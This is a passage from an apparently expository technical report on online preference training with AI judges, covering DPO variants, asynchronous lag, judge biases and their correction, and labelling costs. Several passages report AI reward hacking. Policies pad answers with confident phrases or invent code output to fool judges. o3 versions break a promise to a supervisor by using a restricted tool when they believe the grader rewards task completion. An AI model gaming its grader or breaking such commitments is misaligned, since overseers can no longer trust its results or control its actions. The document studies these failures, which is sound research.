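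The Arena-Hard scores are less reassuring. With GPT-4o as the judge, s = 10 kept only about 40% of online DPO's lead, though s = 5 kept nearly all of it. With GPT-4-1106 as the judge, s = 10 and s = 1 were almost level (59.4 and 60.1). A short interval probably reduces performance only slightly, though on chat the loss may start to show at around ten updates. The researchers found s = 100 too unstable to use for chat. They had only 1,000 chat prompts, so 32 updates covered the whole set.

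On mathematics, the researchers updated the reference policy along with the copy of the model that wrote the responses, while offline DPO kept the original reference. This could account for some of the difference on mathematics, but not for the much larger gap on chat, where the reference stayed fixed in every run.

When online DPO trained on mathematics with a fixed reference, its responses could collapse to a very short length, and its reward on held-out problems fell. Refreshing the reference prevented this. But at s = 1, a refreshed reference is identical to the policy at the start of each update, so the log-ratio h is always zero and the loss no longer keeps the policy close to the original model.

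In online and semi-online chat training, by contrast, responses grew longer because the reward model scored long ones higher. To limit this effect, the researchers used length-adjusted rewards to choose which version of each model to test. Online chat training improved results on AlpacaEval but lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.

### Direct Nash Optimization

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, generates new responses much less often and puts more effort into choosing the pairs. Like online IPO, it aims for a Nash equilibrium, which still makes sense as a goal when a group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

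In theory, the reward for a response is its chance of beating a response from the current policy π_t:

r_t(x, y) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with y′ drawn from π_t

The next policy is proportional to π_t(y | x) · exp(r_t(x, y) / η). This has the same form as the RLHF solution, with the current policy as the reference and η in place of β. Computing the reward exactly would mean comparing every possible response with many others, so the practical version uses ratings. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented it as follows:

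1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt in the batch, and a stronger teacher model supplies a sixth.
2. An AI judge sees all six together and scores each from 0 to 6 with a rubric.
3. Every response that scores at least 5 becomes a winner, paired with each response that scores at least two points less. A one-point margin is enough when the policy's response beats the teacher's.
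4. Some pairs from earlier rounds go back into the data, up to 30% of the previous round's and 15% of those from the round before.
5. DPO trains the policy on all these pairs, with the policy from the start of the round as the reference.

Suppose the policy's five responses score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the teacher's response scores 5. The policy's 6 beats its own 4, 3 and 2, and it also beats the teacher's 5 because a smaller margin is enough there. The policy's 5 and the teacher's 5 each beat the 3 and the 2. One prompt therefore produces eight pairs, compared with one in OAIF.

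The margin has a theoretical purpose, because DNO's full loss uses soft labels and reduces to the ordinary DPO loss only when the winner is almost certain to be better. But a two-point gap on a rubric is not a measured probability of winning. Tsai and colleagues accept that the theory's guarantees don't apply to this version.

DNO's practical version is semi-online, with a very long interval between new sets of responses. Tsai and colleagues' pair counts imply that the first round of training updated Llama 3.1 8B about 1,500 times, using only responses from the starting model and the teacher.

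### Re-implementing DNO

Tsai and colleagues published their study in November 2026 but ran the experiments in the second half of 2024. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds, each on a different third of about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4o was both teacher and judge. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval.

| Model | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
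|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 31.7% | 2,237 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 2,173 |
| DNO, first round | 39.0% | 3,281 |
| DNO, second round | 41.6% | 3,626 |
| DNO, third round | 45.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | 41.4% | 1,873 |

More than half of the gain came in the first round, before the policy had refreshed any responses. The other two rounds added 6.3 points, but they also involved new prompts and more training, so it isn't clear how much of that improvement came from fresher responses.

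The teacher's answers may have mattered more. In a separate set of runs, the full method scored 43.9%. Removing the teacher's answers lowered this to 37.0%, the same as offline DPO, even though the policy still sampled and learned from its own new responses in every round. Part of DNO's gain may therefore come from imitating a stronger model, so Sharma and colleagues' objection to RLAIF applies here too. In the main run, the teacher's answer won in about half of the new pairs in the first round and in 28% by the third.

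Reusing earlier pairs also seemed to help. A run that started from an SFT model scored 35.0% without them, against 44.9% for a similar run that kept them. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a policy trained only on fresh data may start making old mistakes again because the data no longer includes examples of them.

Other choices mattered less. Varying the number of responses sampled per prompt from one to seven, or the minimum margin from one to five, changed the win rate by about two points, with no clear trend.

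Length makes these results harder to interpret. Llama's answers became about 70% longer over the three rounds. When Tsai and colleagues trained Mistral 7B the same way, its answers grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters while its win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. The rubric did not explicitly control for length.

The length correction also gives an odd result in the test without teacher answers. Before correction, the two win rates were nearly equal, at 41.8% with the teacher's answers and 40.9% without them. The correction raised the first to 43.9% and lowered the second to 37.0%, although one might expect it to lower the first, since that model's responses were twice as long. The seven-point benefit of teacher answers therefore depends almost entirely on a statistical adjustment that nobody has validated for responses this long.

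Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, apart from trying two learning rates, and they acknowledge the missing controls. They didn't fine-tune Llama on GPT-4o's answers alone, which would have tested Sharma and colleagues' explanation. They also didn't use the whole training budget on the first round's pairs, which would have tested whether refreshing the responses helps. Their offline DPO model was trained on older responses from other models, so it can't replace either control. Their online DPO model scored 29.9%, below the starting model, but they had barely tuned it and draw no conclusion from it. GPT-4o also judged the final test, which makes the evaluation partly circular.

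### How asynchronous training limits lag

In semi-online training, the learner may still have to wait for the slowest response in each batch. This has become a bigger problem as models write long chains of reasoning. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *DORA* that generating responses takes 50–80% of the time in each training step, and that the longest 1% of responses can be more than ten times the median length. Asynchronous training generates responses and updates the model at the same time on separate hardware, and the learner uses whichever responses are ready.

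The learner may then receive responses from several versions of the policy at once. To control this, developers set a maximum lag K:

version of the learner − version that wrote the response ≤ K

With a maximum lag of K = 3 updates, version 10 of the policy can train on responses from versions 7 to 10. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) distinguishes this lag from drift, which is how far the policy's token probabilities have moved. It also distinguishes fresh data from recent data. A response is fresh if the learner hasn't used it yet, even if it came from an old version of the policy.

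*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the lag into updates made while the model is writing a response and updates made while the finished response waits for the learner. An AI judge would add to the second part, because a response can't be used until it has a label. In the paper's experiments on mathematics, allowing a larger lag slowed early learning.

The simplest way to enforce the limit is to discard any response that is too old, but this tends to remove long responses, which take the most time to generate. Another is to switch to the new weights in the middle of a response, so that several versions of the policy write parts of the same text. DORA instead runs several versions at once and finishes each response with the version that began it. It retires the oldest version only after collecting all of that version's responses.

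*Periodic Asynchrony* (Lu and Luo, 2025) avoids lag by updating the policy only after processing a whole batch, so the same version generates every response in it. The learner starts computing gradients as soon as the first response arrives, while the rest of the batch is still being generated. If generation and training take equal time, this overlap can roughly halve the length of a step, and Lu and Luo measured about twice the throughput. The learner must still wait for the longest response before each update.

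### How much lag is tolerable

Lambert notes that asynchronous systems are built on the assumption that nearly on-policy data is good enough. Systems from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this, but their limits on how old a response can be range from a few model updates to more than a hundred.

DORA's training reward with K = 3 closely followed that of synchronous training over 100 steps on a 32-billion-parameter model, and its throughput was up to 2.12 times as high. Two other asynchronous methods ended with lower rewards. One trained on responses only one step old, so the size of the lag can't be the only factor. Meituan has also used DORA to train a model with about 560 billion parameters.

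*AReaL* (2025) limits the lag and modifies PPO to handle older responses. It reports training up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous training, with equal or better final performance. In *RLAX* (2025), raising the maximum lag from 16 to 32 cut the average step from 75 to 45 seconds without slowing learning per step in the main experiments. High lag slowed learning in other tests, which used a 3-billion-parameter model and only ten training examples. *RLAX* recommends trial runs because the tolerable lag depends on the task.

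Large lags are a particular problem for policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and GRPO. These methods correct for old responses by weighting each one by how much more or less likely it is under the current policy than under the policy that wrote it. Small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long response. If each of 500 tokens is now 1% more likely, the whole response is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, times as likely. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few responses with very large weights can dominate an update. Their method makes smaller updates when this happens, and training stayed stable with responses up to 128 steps old.

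DPO has no such weights, because its loss doesn't depend on which model wrote the responses. Alternatives to policy-gradient methods also exist for reasoning tasks. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method equalled or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code, and was more sample-efficient.

A lag limit means little without the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the lag limit and the learning rate while training Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics, with no additional correction for old responses. In some runs the reward suddenly collapsed.

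| Updates between refreshes | Highest learning rate that stayed stable | Lowest learning rate that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 32 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Whether a run collapsed depended roughly on the interval multiplied by the learning rate. Every run with a product of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed, and every run at or below 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ stayed stable. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate to keep training stable.

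In the runs that collapsed, the interval did not affect when collapse happened. They collapsed after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷. Some improved at first, so a short trial can make an unstable setting look safe.

This threshold doesn't carry over directly to DPO. The Meta and NYU researchers used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so in their successful mathematics run with s = 100, the product of the learning rate and s was 10⁻⁴, about 30 times the level at which Song and colleagues' runs collapsed. DPO may be less sensitive to older responses. The optimiser could also explain some of the difference, because the mathematics runs used a setting that shrinks small updates. The chat runs used a more usual setting and were unstable at s = 100, but they worked at s = 10, where the product was still three times Song and colleagues' threshold.

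## Judge bias during training and its correction

Sampling new responses keeps the training data close to what the policy writes, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate. The harm from a judge's mistakes depends less on their number than on whether they follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### Random errors and systematic bias

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, and a judge copies their choices but flips one label in five at random. A then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of its comparisons. The reward gap implied by the labels shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, so training still pushes towards A, but less strongly. If A and B are equally good, each still wins 50% of the time after random flips.

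Now suppose the judge has a mild taste for length instead. Given two equally good responses, it picks the longer one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The ideal DPO solution multiplies the odds of the longer response by

exp(ln 1.5 / β)

With β = 0.1, this is about 58. If the reference policy writes the two responses equally often, the trained policy writes the longer one 98% of the time. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the 60% more precise.

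The calculation assumes that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that there are enough labels to estimate the 60% accurately, and that training reaches the exact solution. Real training usually stops earlier, so the effect should be smaller. But two common practices could make it larger. OAIF turns each judgement into a single winner, so if the judge gives the longer response a probability of 0.6 every time, every label favours it and the DPO loss has no finite minimum. And if developers reset the reference policy to the latest policy after each round, the ideal solution multiplies the odds by 58 again each round. This may be one reason why answers kept growing when Tsai and colleagues re-implemented Rosset and colleagues' method, DNO.

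Experiments on reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, which pass or fail each answer, show a similar contrast. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checkers that make mistakes. If a checker accepts wrong answers at random with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, so 60% of it remains when both are 20%. In one of the studies, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%.

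Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added systematic errors to an accurate checker for arithmetic problems. One version accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and the policy learned to open with it. Another accepted any response containing "python", and the policy learned to write Python-like code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stalled at 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and fell to 0.6% with the "python" checker, compared with 85.6% with an accurate one.

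These outcomes depended on how often the policy produced the trigger by chance and how much extra reward the trigger brought. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict them. The policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

AI judges can fail in the same way. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, the judge tended to accept responses that merely opened as if they were about to reason, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". Comparing two fresh responses, as OAIF does, offers some protection, because a favoured phrase gives neither response an advantage once both contain it. The comparison can still favour length, because one response can be longer than the other until both reach the length limit.

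### Length bias

Length bias is difficult to measure because a longer response may be better. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two ways to test for it. Researchers can rewrite a response to be longer without adding information, but this may also change its style or fluency. Or they can compare several natural responses of different lengths, but then they can't be sure that the responses are equally good.

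Training can amplify a labeller's bias toward formatting as well as length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) used a reward model's labels to train versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 with DPO. In the handful of examples it gives, the trained models' answers are longer and have more bold text and paragraphs. The increase in length matches the results of several of the larger experiments on online DPO.

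Simple length penalties may not shorten responses much. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), subtracting a length penalty from the reward shortened the responses from iterative DPO by only about 1%, and adding a length term to the DPO loss shortened them by about 6%. Guo and colleagues shortened responses much more by asking the judge to favor short answers, but their models lost some or most of the gain in human ratings.

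### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own writing. Comparing average scores can't establish self-preference, because a strong model's responses may deserve higher scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores that ten recent models gave their own responses with the scores they gave other models' responses. GPT-5.5 scored its own responses 0.86 points higher and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher, but Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences.

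*Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead measured self-preference against the judgments of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. This method separates bias from quality only if those three models judge quality correctly, and they may have biases of their own.

In OAIF, the policy writes both responses, so the judge can't favour one because of who wrote it. But it can favour the response closer to its own style, possibly because judges prefer familiar text, and training would then move the policy towards that style. To test this explanation, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) records the probability each judge assigns to the text it evaluates, then checks how much this explains any preference for models from the judge's own family.

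### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on a related model's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

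The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges, but only 40% when Gemini does. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate with GPT-4o as the judge is 20% higher than that. Gemini's student gains just as much when Gemini judges, so the score is 20%.

The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and about zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama. The second result doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased, because the score depends on disagreement between the two judges and would also be zero if they had the same bias.

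Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

| Source of the student's training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the same family | 2.8% |

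Leakage was much weaker with AI feedback than with imitation. When GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between responses and the students were trained on those choices with DPO, the leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. The experiment used one round of offline DPO and one pair of judges, so it doesn't show how much leakage would build up over a long online run.

The judges didn't seem to recognise their students' responses, identifying them correctly only 30–53% of the time when Li and colleagues asked them to. A small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the responses contained traces of the teachers. Rewriting the responses to remove stylistic features reduced the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that the judges were responding to style.

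### Checking a policy while it trains

A rising score from the training judge can't show that the policy is improving, because the policy could also raise its score by learning to exploit the judge. Even a useless response can score highly. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) constructed a fixed response, unrelated to any instruction, that achieved an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. They designed it to fool the judge, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would find anything similar.

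Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw a policy learn on its own to exploit its judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, with the same model as judge. After each response, they asked the judge "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the true answers. But as training continued, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had started to fill its responses with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

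The method is close to d-RLAIF, so the experiment shows that scoring fresh responses directly doesn't prevent this failure. It leaves open whether a much stronger judge would fail too, or whether DPO on pairwise comparisons would collapse in the same way.

Rentschler and Roberts could detect the collapse because the problems had known answers. For open-ended tasks, developers need other evidence, and a judge's past accuracy may not hold for the policy's new responses. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Human labels are more trustworthy but slow to collect, and by the time a batch is labelled, the policy may no longer write such responses.

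A held-out judge, which takes no part in training, takes little enough compute to run on every version of the policy. If the policy's win rate against its starting point rises from 50% to 80% with the training judge but only to 60% with the held-out judge, much of the apparent gain is probably specific to the training judge. If both rise to 80%, either the policy has improved or the judges share a bias.

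Judges often share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of four different models during training, and accuracy still collapsed. Li and colleagues' results suggest choosing a held-out judge from a different family than the training judge, though the two may still share errors.

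A small stream of human labels can reveal a bias that both judges share, but it gives only an imprecise measure of overall quality. For a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 comparisons and still about 3 with 1,000.

Human labels are more informative when developers check which kind of response the judge favored in the disagreements. Suppose people label 200 recent pairs and disagree with the judge on 50. If the judge's errors are unrelated to length, it should have picked the longer response in about 25 of those 50 pairs, and rarely in more than 32. If it picked the longer response in 40, it probably favors length more than the raters do. This test won't detect a preference for length that the raters share.

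Including trusted labels in the training signal can also prevent a collapse. Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the true answer for 10% of the prompts, and accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. Raising the judge's probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% gains the policy less than 0.1, but if a judge that has been given the answer lowers it to 0.01%, the policy loses about 9. This works for arithmetic, where one trusted answer is enough to check a response, but human preferences are less certain.

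### Combining AI labels with fewer human ones

Adding some human labels to a large set of AI labels leaves most of the bias in place. Suppose 80% of the labels come from the judge that picks the longer response 60% of the time, and the rest come from people with no preference for length. The longer response still wins 58% of the comparisons, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the model's odds of producing it by about 25.

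Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to estimate the judge's error and subtract it. The judge labels the human-labelled pairs as well, so each of those pairs has two labels. Debiased DPO (DB-DPO) minimises

average DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average of w · (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label)

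The correction uses only the pairs that both the judge and a person labelled. The difference in loss between the two labels is zero when they agree and βh when they disagree, where h is the policy's shift towards the response that the person chose. Each disagreement therefore gives the policy a constant push towards the human choice.

In the length example, the judge would pick the longer response in 60% of the double-labelled pairs and people would pick it in 50%. Subtracting the 10-point difference brings the effective preference back to 50%, so the odds no longer change. This requires an accurate estimate, because if the sample showed a difference of only 8 points, the remaining 2 points would still multiply the odds by about 2.2.

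The weight w corrects for differences in where the responses came from. The AI-labelled pairs come from the SFT model, while the human-labelled pairs may come from an older dataset. A pair counts for more if the SFT model is more likely than the dataset's source to produce those two responses. Xia and colleagues estimate the ratio of these two probabilities with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets.

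They also prove a limit on how far the learned policy's reward can fall below the best policy's. The limit shrinks as either set of labels grows, and the method needs fewer human labels if the judge rarely disagrees with people. The proof assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both sets have the same mix of prompts, and that the human-labelled data cover every kind of response in the AI-labelled data.

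Debiased IPO (DIPO) doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption and works online. At each step, the current policy writes one response to each prompt and the reference policy writes two. The judge estimates how often the current policy's response wins. DIPO then subtracts from that win rate an estimate of the judge's bias, which it gets by reweighting the human-labelled pairs to resemble the new comparisons.

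Reweighting becomes harder as the policy moves away from the human-labelled data, because some ratios become huge and others tiny. Xia and colleagues limit the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25 in their experiments, so no pair can count more than about 1.6 times as much as another, even if the policy would no longer write anything like the second. The bias estimate can therefore become outdated, as a reward model can. The theory doesn't cover this because it assumes unlimited weights.

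### How well the corrections worked

Xia and colleagues tested both methods with deliberately biased judges. They adjusted Qwen3-1.7B to favour longer text for summaries and, for dialogue, text to which it assigned higher probability, a form of self-preference. These judges agreed with the trusted labels only 63% and 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the training labels were trusted. The table shows win rates against responses from the original datasets, with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna as evaluators.

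| Method | Summaries (Haiku) | Summaries (GPT) | Dialogue (Haiku) | Dialogue (GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, mixed labels | 71.8% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 53.8% |
| DB-DPO | 74.6% | 74.1% | 59.7% | 55.4% |
| DPO, trusted labels only | 81.6% | 77.2% | 64.5% | 58.9% |
| Online IPO, mixed labels | 65.6% | 67.7% | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| DIPO | 69.8% | 67.0% | 60.6% | 57.1% |
| DIPO+ | 75.8% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 57.6% |
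| Online IPO, trusted labels only | 78.3% | 77.2% | 63.6% | 59.1% |

DB-DPO closed roughly 30–40% of the gap between mixed and fully trusted labels. The gains on dialogue are about as large as the reported statistical uncertainty, which doesn't include variation between training runs.

The correction may help more than extra trusted labels. With Haiku as the evaluator, DB-DPO with 10% trusted labels did slightly better on summaries than ordinary DPO with 30% (73.4% against 72.5%). With GPT as the evaluator, ordinary DPO did better by a tiny margin.

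DIPO's results also depend on the evaluator. On summaries, it beat online IPO by four points with Haiku as the evaluator but did slightly worse with GPT. When the researchers raised the trusted share to 30%, it was five points behind online IPO with GPT as the evaluator. DIPO+ did better by adding a term based only on the trusted labels, but this also halves the effective strength of the KL penalty, so some of its gain may come from letting the policy move further from the reference policy.

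The largest limitation is that Haiku supplied the trusted labels for both tasks, in place of people. The experiments therefore show that these methods can move a policy from one AI system's preferences towards another's. Further tests are needed to see whether the methods work as well with human labels, which are noisier and less consistent.

### Updating the criteria as the policy improves

Human labels can correct a consistent bias, but a judge may also stop being able to distinguish between responses. As a policy improves, all its responses may meet general criteria such as clarity, so their scores become nearly equal and training has little to learn from. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, addresses this by writing new criteria for each set of responses:

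1. The current policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. A generator model reads them and writes yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5.
3. A fixed verifier model checks each response against each criterion, and the weighted share of criteria it meets becomes its score.
4. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to update the policy.

Between rounds of policy training, the researchers also train the generator on the latest policy's responses. Part of the generator's reward is the average of v(1 − v) over the criteria, where v is the share of responses that meet a criterion. A criterion scores 0.25 if half the responses meet it and 0 if they all do.

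This reward alone could encourage useless distinctions. Swapping every "yes" and "no" would reverse the ranking without changing the reward. The researchers therefore apply the same criteria to anchors, which are older responses with a known ranking, and also reward the generator when the scores agree with that ranking.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this method and with several alternatives, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash to evaluate the results.

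| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 50.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Nemotron reward model, 70B | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone, 235B generator | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 |
| DynamicRubric, 8B generator | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 |

The Nemotron reward model was more accurate than DynamicRubric on four of six preference benchmarks, but the policy trained with it did much worse. The more accurate of Lee and colleagues' two reward models also produced the worse policy.

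The researchers tested whether updating the generator matters by training the improved policy for another round with either the old generator or one updated on the policy's latest responses. The updated generator gave larger gains on all four writing benchmarks. Training the generator further on the original policy's responses could make it worse.

DynamicRubric keeps responses distinguishable, but that doesn't by itself remove bias. If the anchor rankings favour long answers, the criteria can too. The verifier never changes, so its mistakes remain. The benchmark results also came from AI judges. Tencent also tested a model trained this way in WeChat Search, where it increased searches and time spent, and now uses it for all AI answers there. The company didn't publish the figures, and people may spend more time with an answer for reasons other than its accuracy.

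Developers can also train the judge to ignore irrelevant features. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on examples that varied the order, length, format and origin of responses without changing their meaning. Its agreement with human labels rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. The test set was fixed, so this result doesn't show how accurate the judge would remain if a policy were trained against it.

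### Policies that aim to please the grader

A policy can exploit a judge without having any concept of one. Rentschler and Roberts's model may simply have learned that certain phrases earned more reward. Reward-seeking is different: the model forms a belief about what its grader rewards and acts on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure this. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a behaviour f and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

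grader gap = rate of f when the grader rewards f − rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the other authority. Changing both preferences at once helps rule out the possibility that the documents merely made the model think of f more often.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The paper reports how often the model broke its promise.

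| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On choices of coding style, the gap also tended to grow during training when the grader was one of the two authorities. It changed much less when neither authority was the grader, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient. To check the method, the researchers measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

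These results are only indirect evidence about AI feedback. The o3 run aimed to improve capabilities, and the study doesn't compare AI judges with other graders, or compare reinforcement learning with online DPO. The beliefs were artificial, so the percentages don't show how often a model would break promises in normal use. But the results show that a model can become more sensitive to its beliefs about what its grader rewards during reinforcement learning.

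Correcting a judge's biases would change what a reward-seeking model gets rewarded for, but not necessarily its habit of seeking approval. Good results from a held-out judge or human raters can't rule out that habit, because the model may behave well whenever it thinks someone is grading it.

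## What judging every response costs

Online feedback needs a label for every new pair of responses, and safeguards such as a held-out judge add to the work. The cost of each label depends mainly on how much text a model reads and writes to produce it.

### From simple programs to judges with tools

The table lists the main ways of checking a response, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Way of checking | Work for each response | Tasks that allow it |
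|---|---|---|
| A program | Matching text, comparing numbers or running code | Mathematics with known answers, code with tests, explicit limits on length or format |
| A reward model | One pass through a trained model, which gives a score | Open-ended tasks similar to those in its training data |
| A judge that gives one token | One pass through a general model, often a larger one | Open-ended tasks where a single reading shows the quality |
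| A judge that reasons first | One pass, then hundreds or thousands of written tokens | Tasks that need step-by-step checking, such as a long argument |
| A judge that uses tools | Several rounds of reading, writing and waiting | Tasks where the judge needs evidence from outside the response |

*RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of large training runs, describes how developers usually judge responses. They use fixed rules where correctness is easy to verify, a reward model where nobody can write such rules, and a stronger general model when they want to avoid the cost of training a reward model.

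Programs can do part of the judging even on open-ended tasks. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had a language model read each prompt before training and turn its explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a required phrase, into short programs. About 5,000 instruction-following prompts yielded 8,887 requirements. Adding the programs' results to a judge's scores raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on three benchmarks from 47.8 to 49.9. But the programs can't check whether a statement is true or an argument is sound.

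Checking responses with a program can also be slow. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, measured how training time was divided for a 14-billion-parameter model. Checking took 5% of the time in each step for mathematics, 7% for tasks with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and 13% for code. The coding responses had to run against tests, and about 5% of prompts reached the 30-second limit, which delayed all the others. RollPacker stops a test early if it runs much longer than any correct response has needed.

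Tools take a lot of compute because the judge may have to process input again after each use. *StageBreaker* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes judges of generated video that request extra frames before giving a verdict. After each request, the judge has to process images and generate reasoning again.

### Counting the calls

OAIF calls the judge twice for each pair of responses, once in each order. At 128 pairs per step, that is 256 calls per step, or about 3.1 million over 12,000 steps.

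Standard RLAIF needs far fewer calls to the judge than online AI feedback (OAIF). Lee and colleagues had 92,000 pairs of summaries to label. Judging each pair in both orders takes 184,000 calls, however long the reinforcement learning lasts. The 12,000-step OAIF run makes about 17 times as many. In RLAIF, the reward model also has to score every new response, but each score takes much less compute than a call to a large judge.

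The number of calls also depends on how many responses the policy generates for each prompt. Scoring n responses individually takes n calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes n(n − 1).

| Responses per prompt | Calls for individual scores | Calls for all pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 240 |

For a batch of 128 prompts with 16 responses each, scoring every response individually takes 2,048 calls to the judge, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 30,720. Few developers would pay for that many comparisons, which is one reason methods that use large groups of responses, such as GRPO, normally use scores.

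The judge can also rate all the responses to a prompt together. When Tsai and colleagues re-implemented DNO, GPT-4o rated six responses to each prompt in a single call, whereas comparing every pair in both orders would have taken 30 calls. But the teacher's answer always came last, so any position bias affected it the same way every time. GPT-4o also sometimes returned fewer than six scores, and the researchers then had to discard the prompt.

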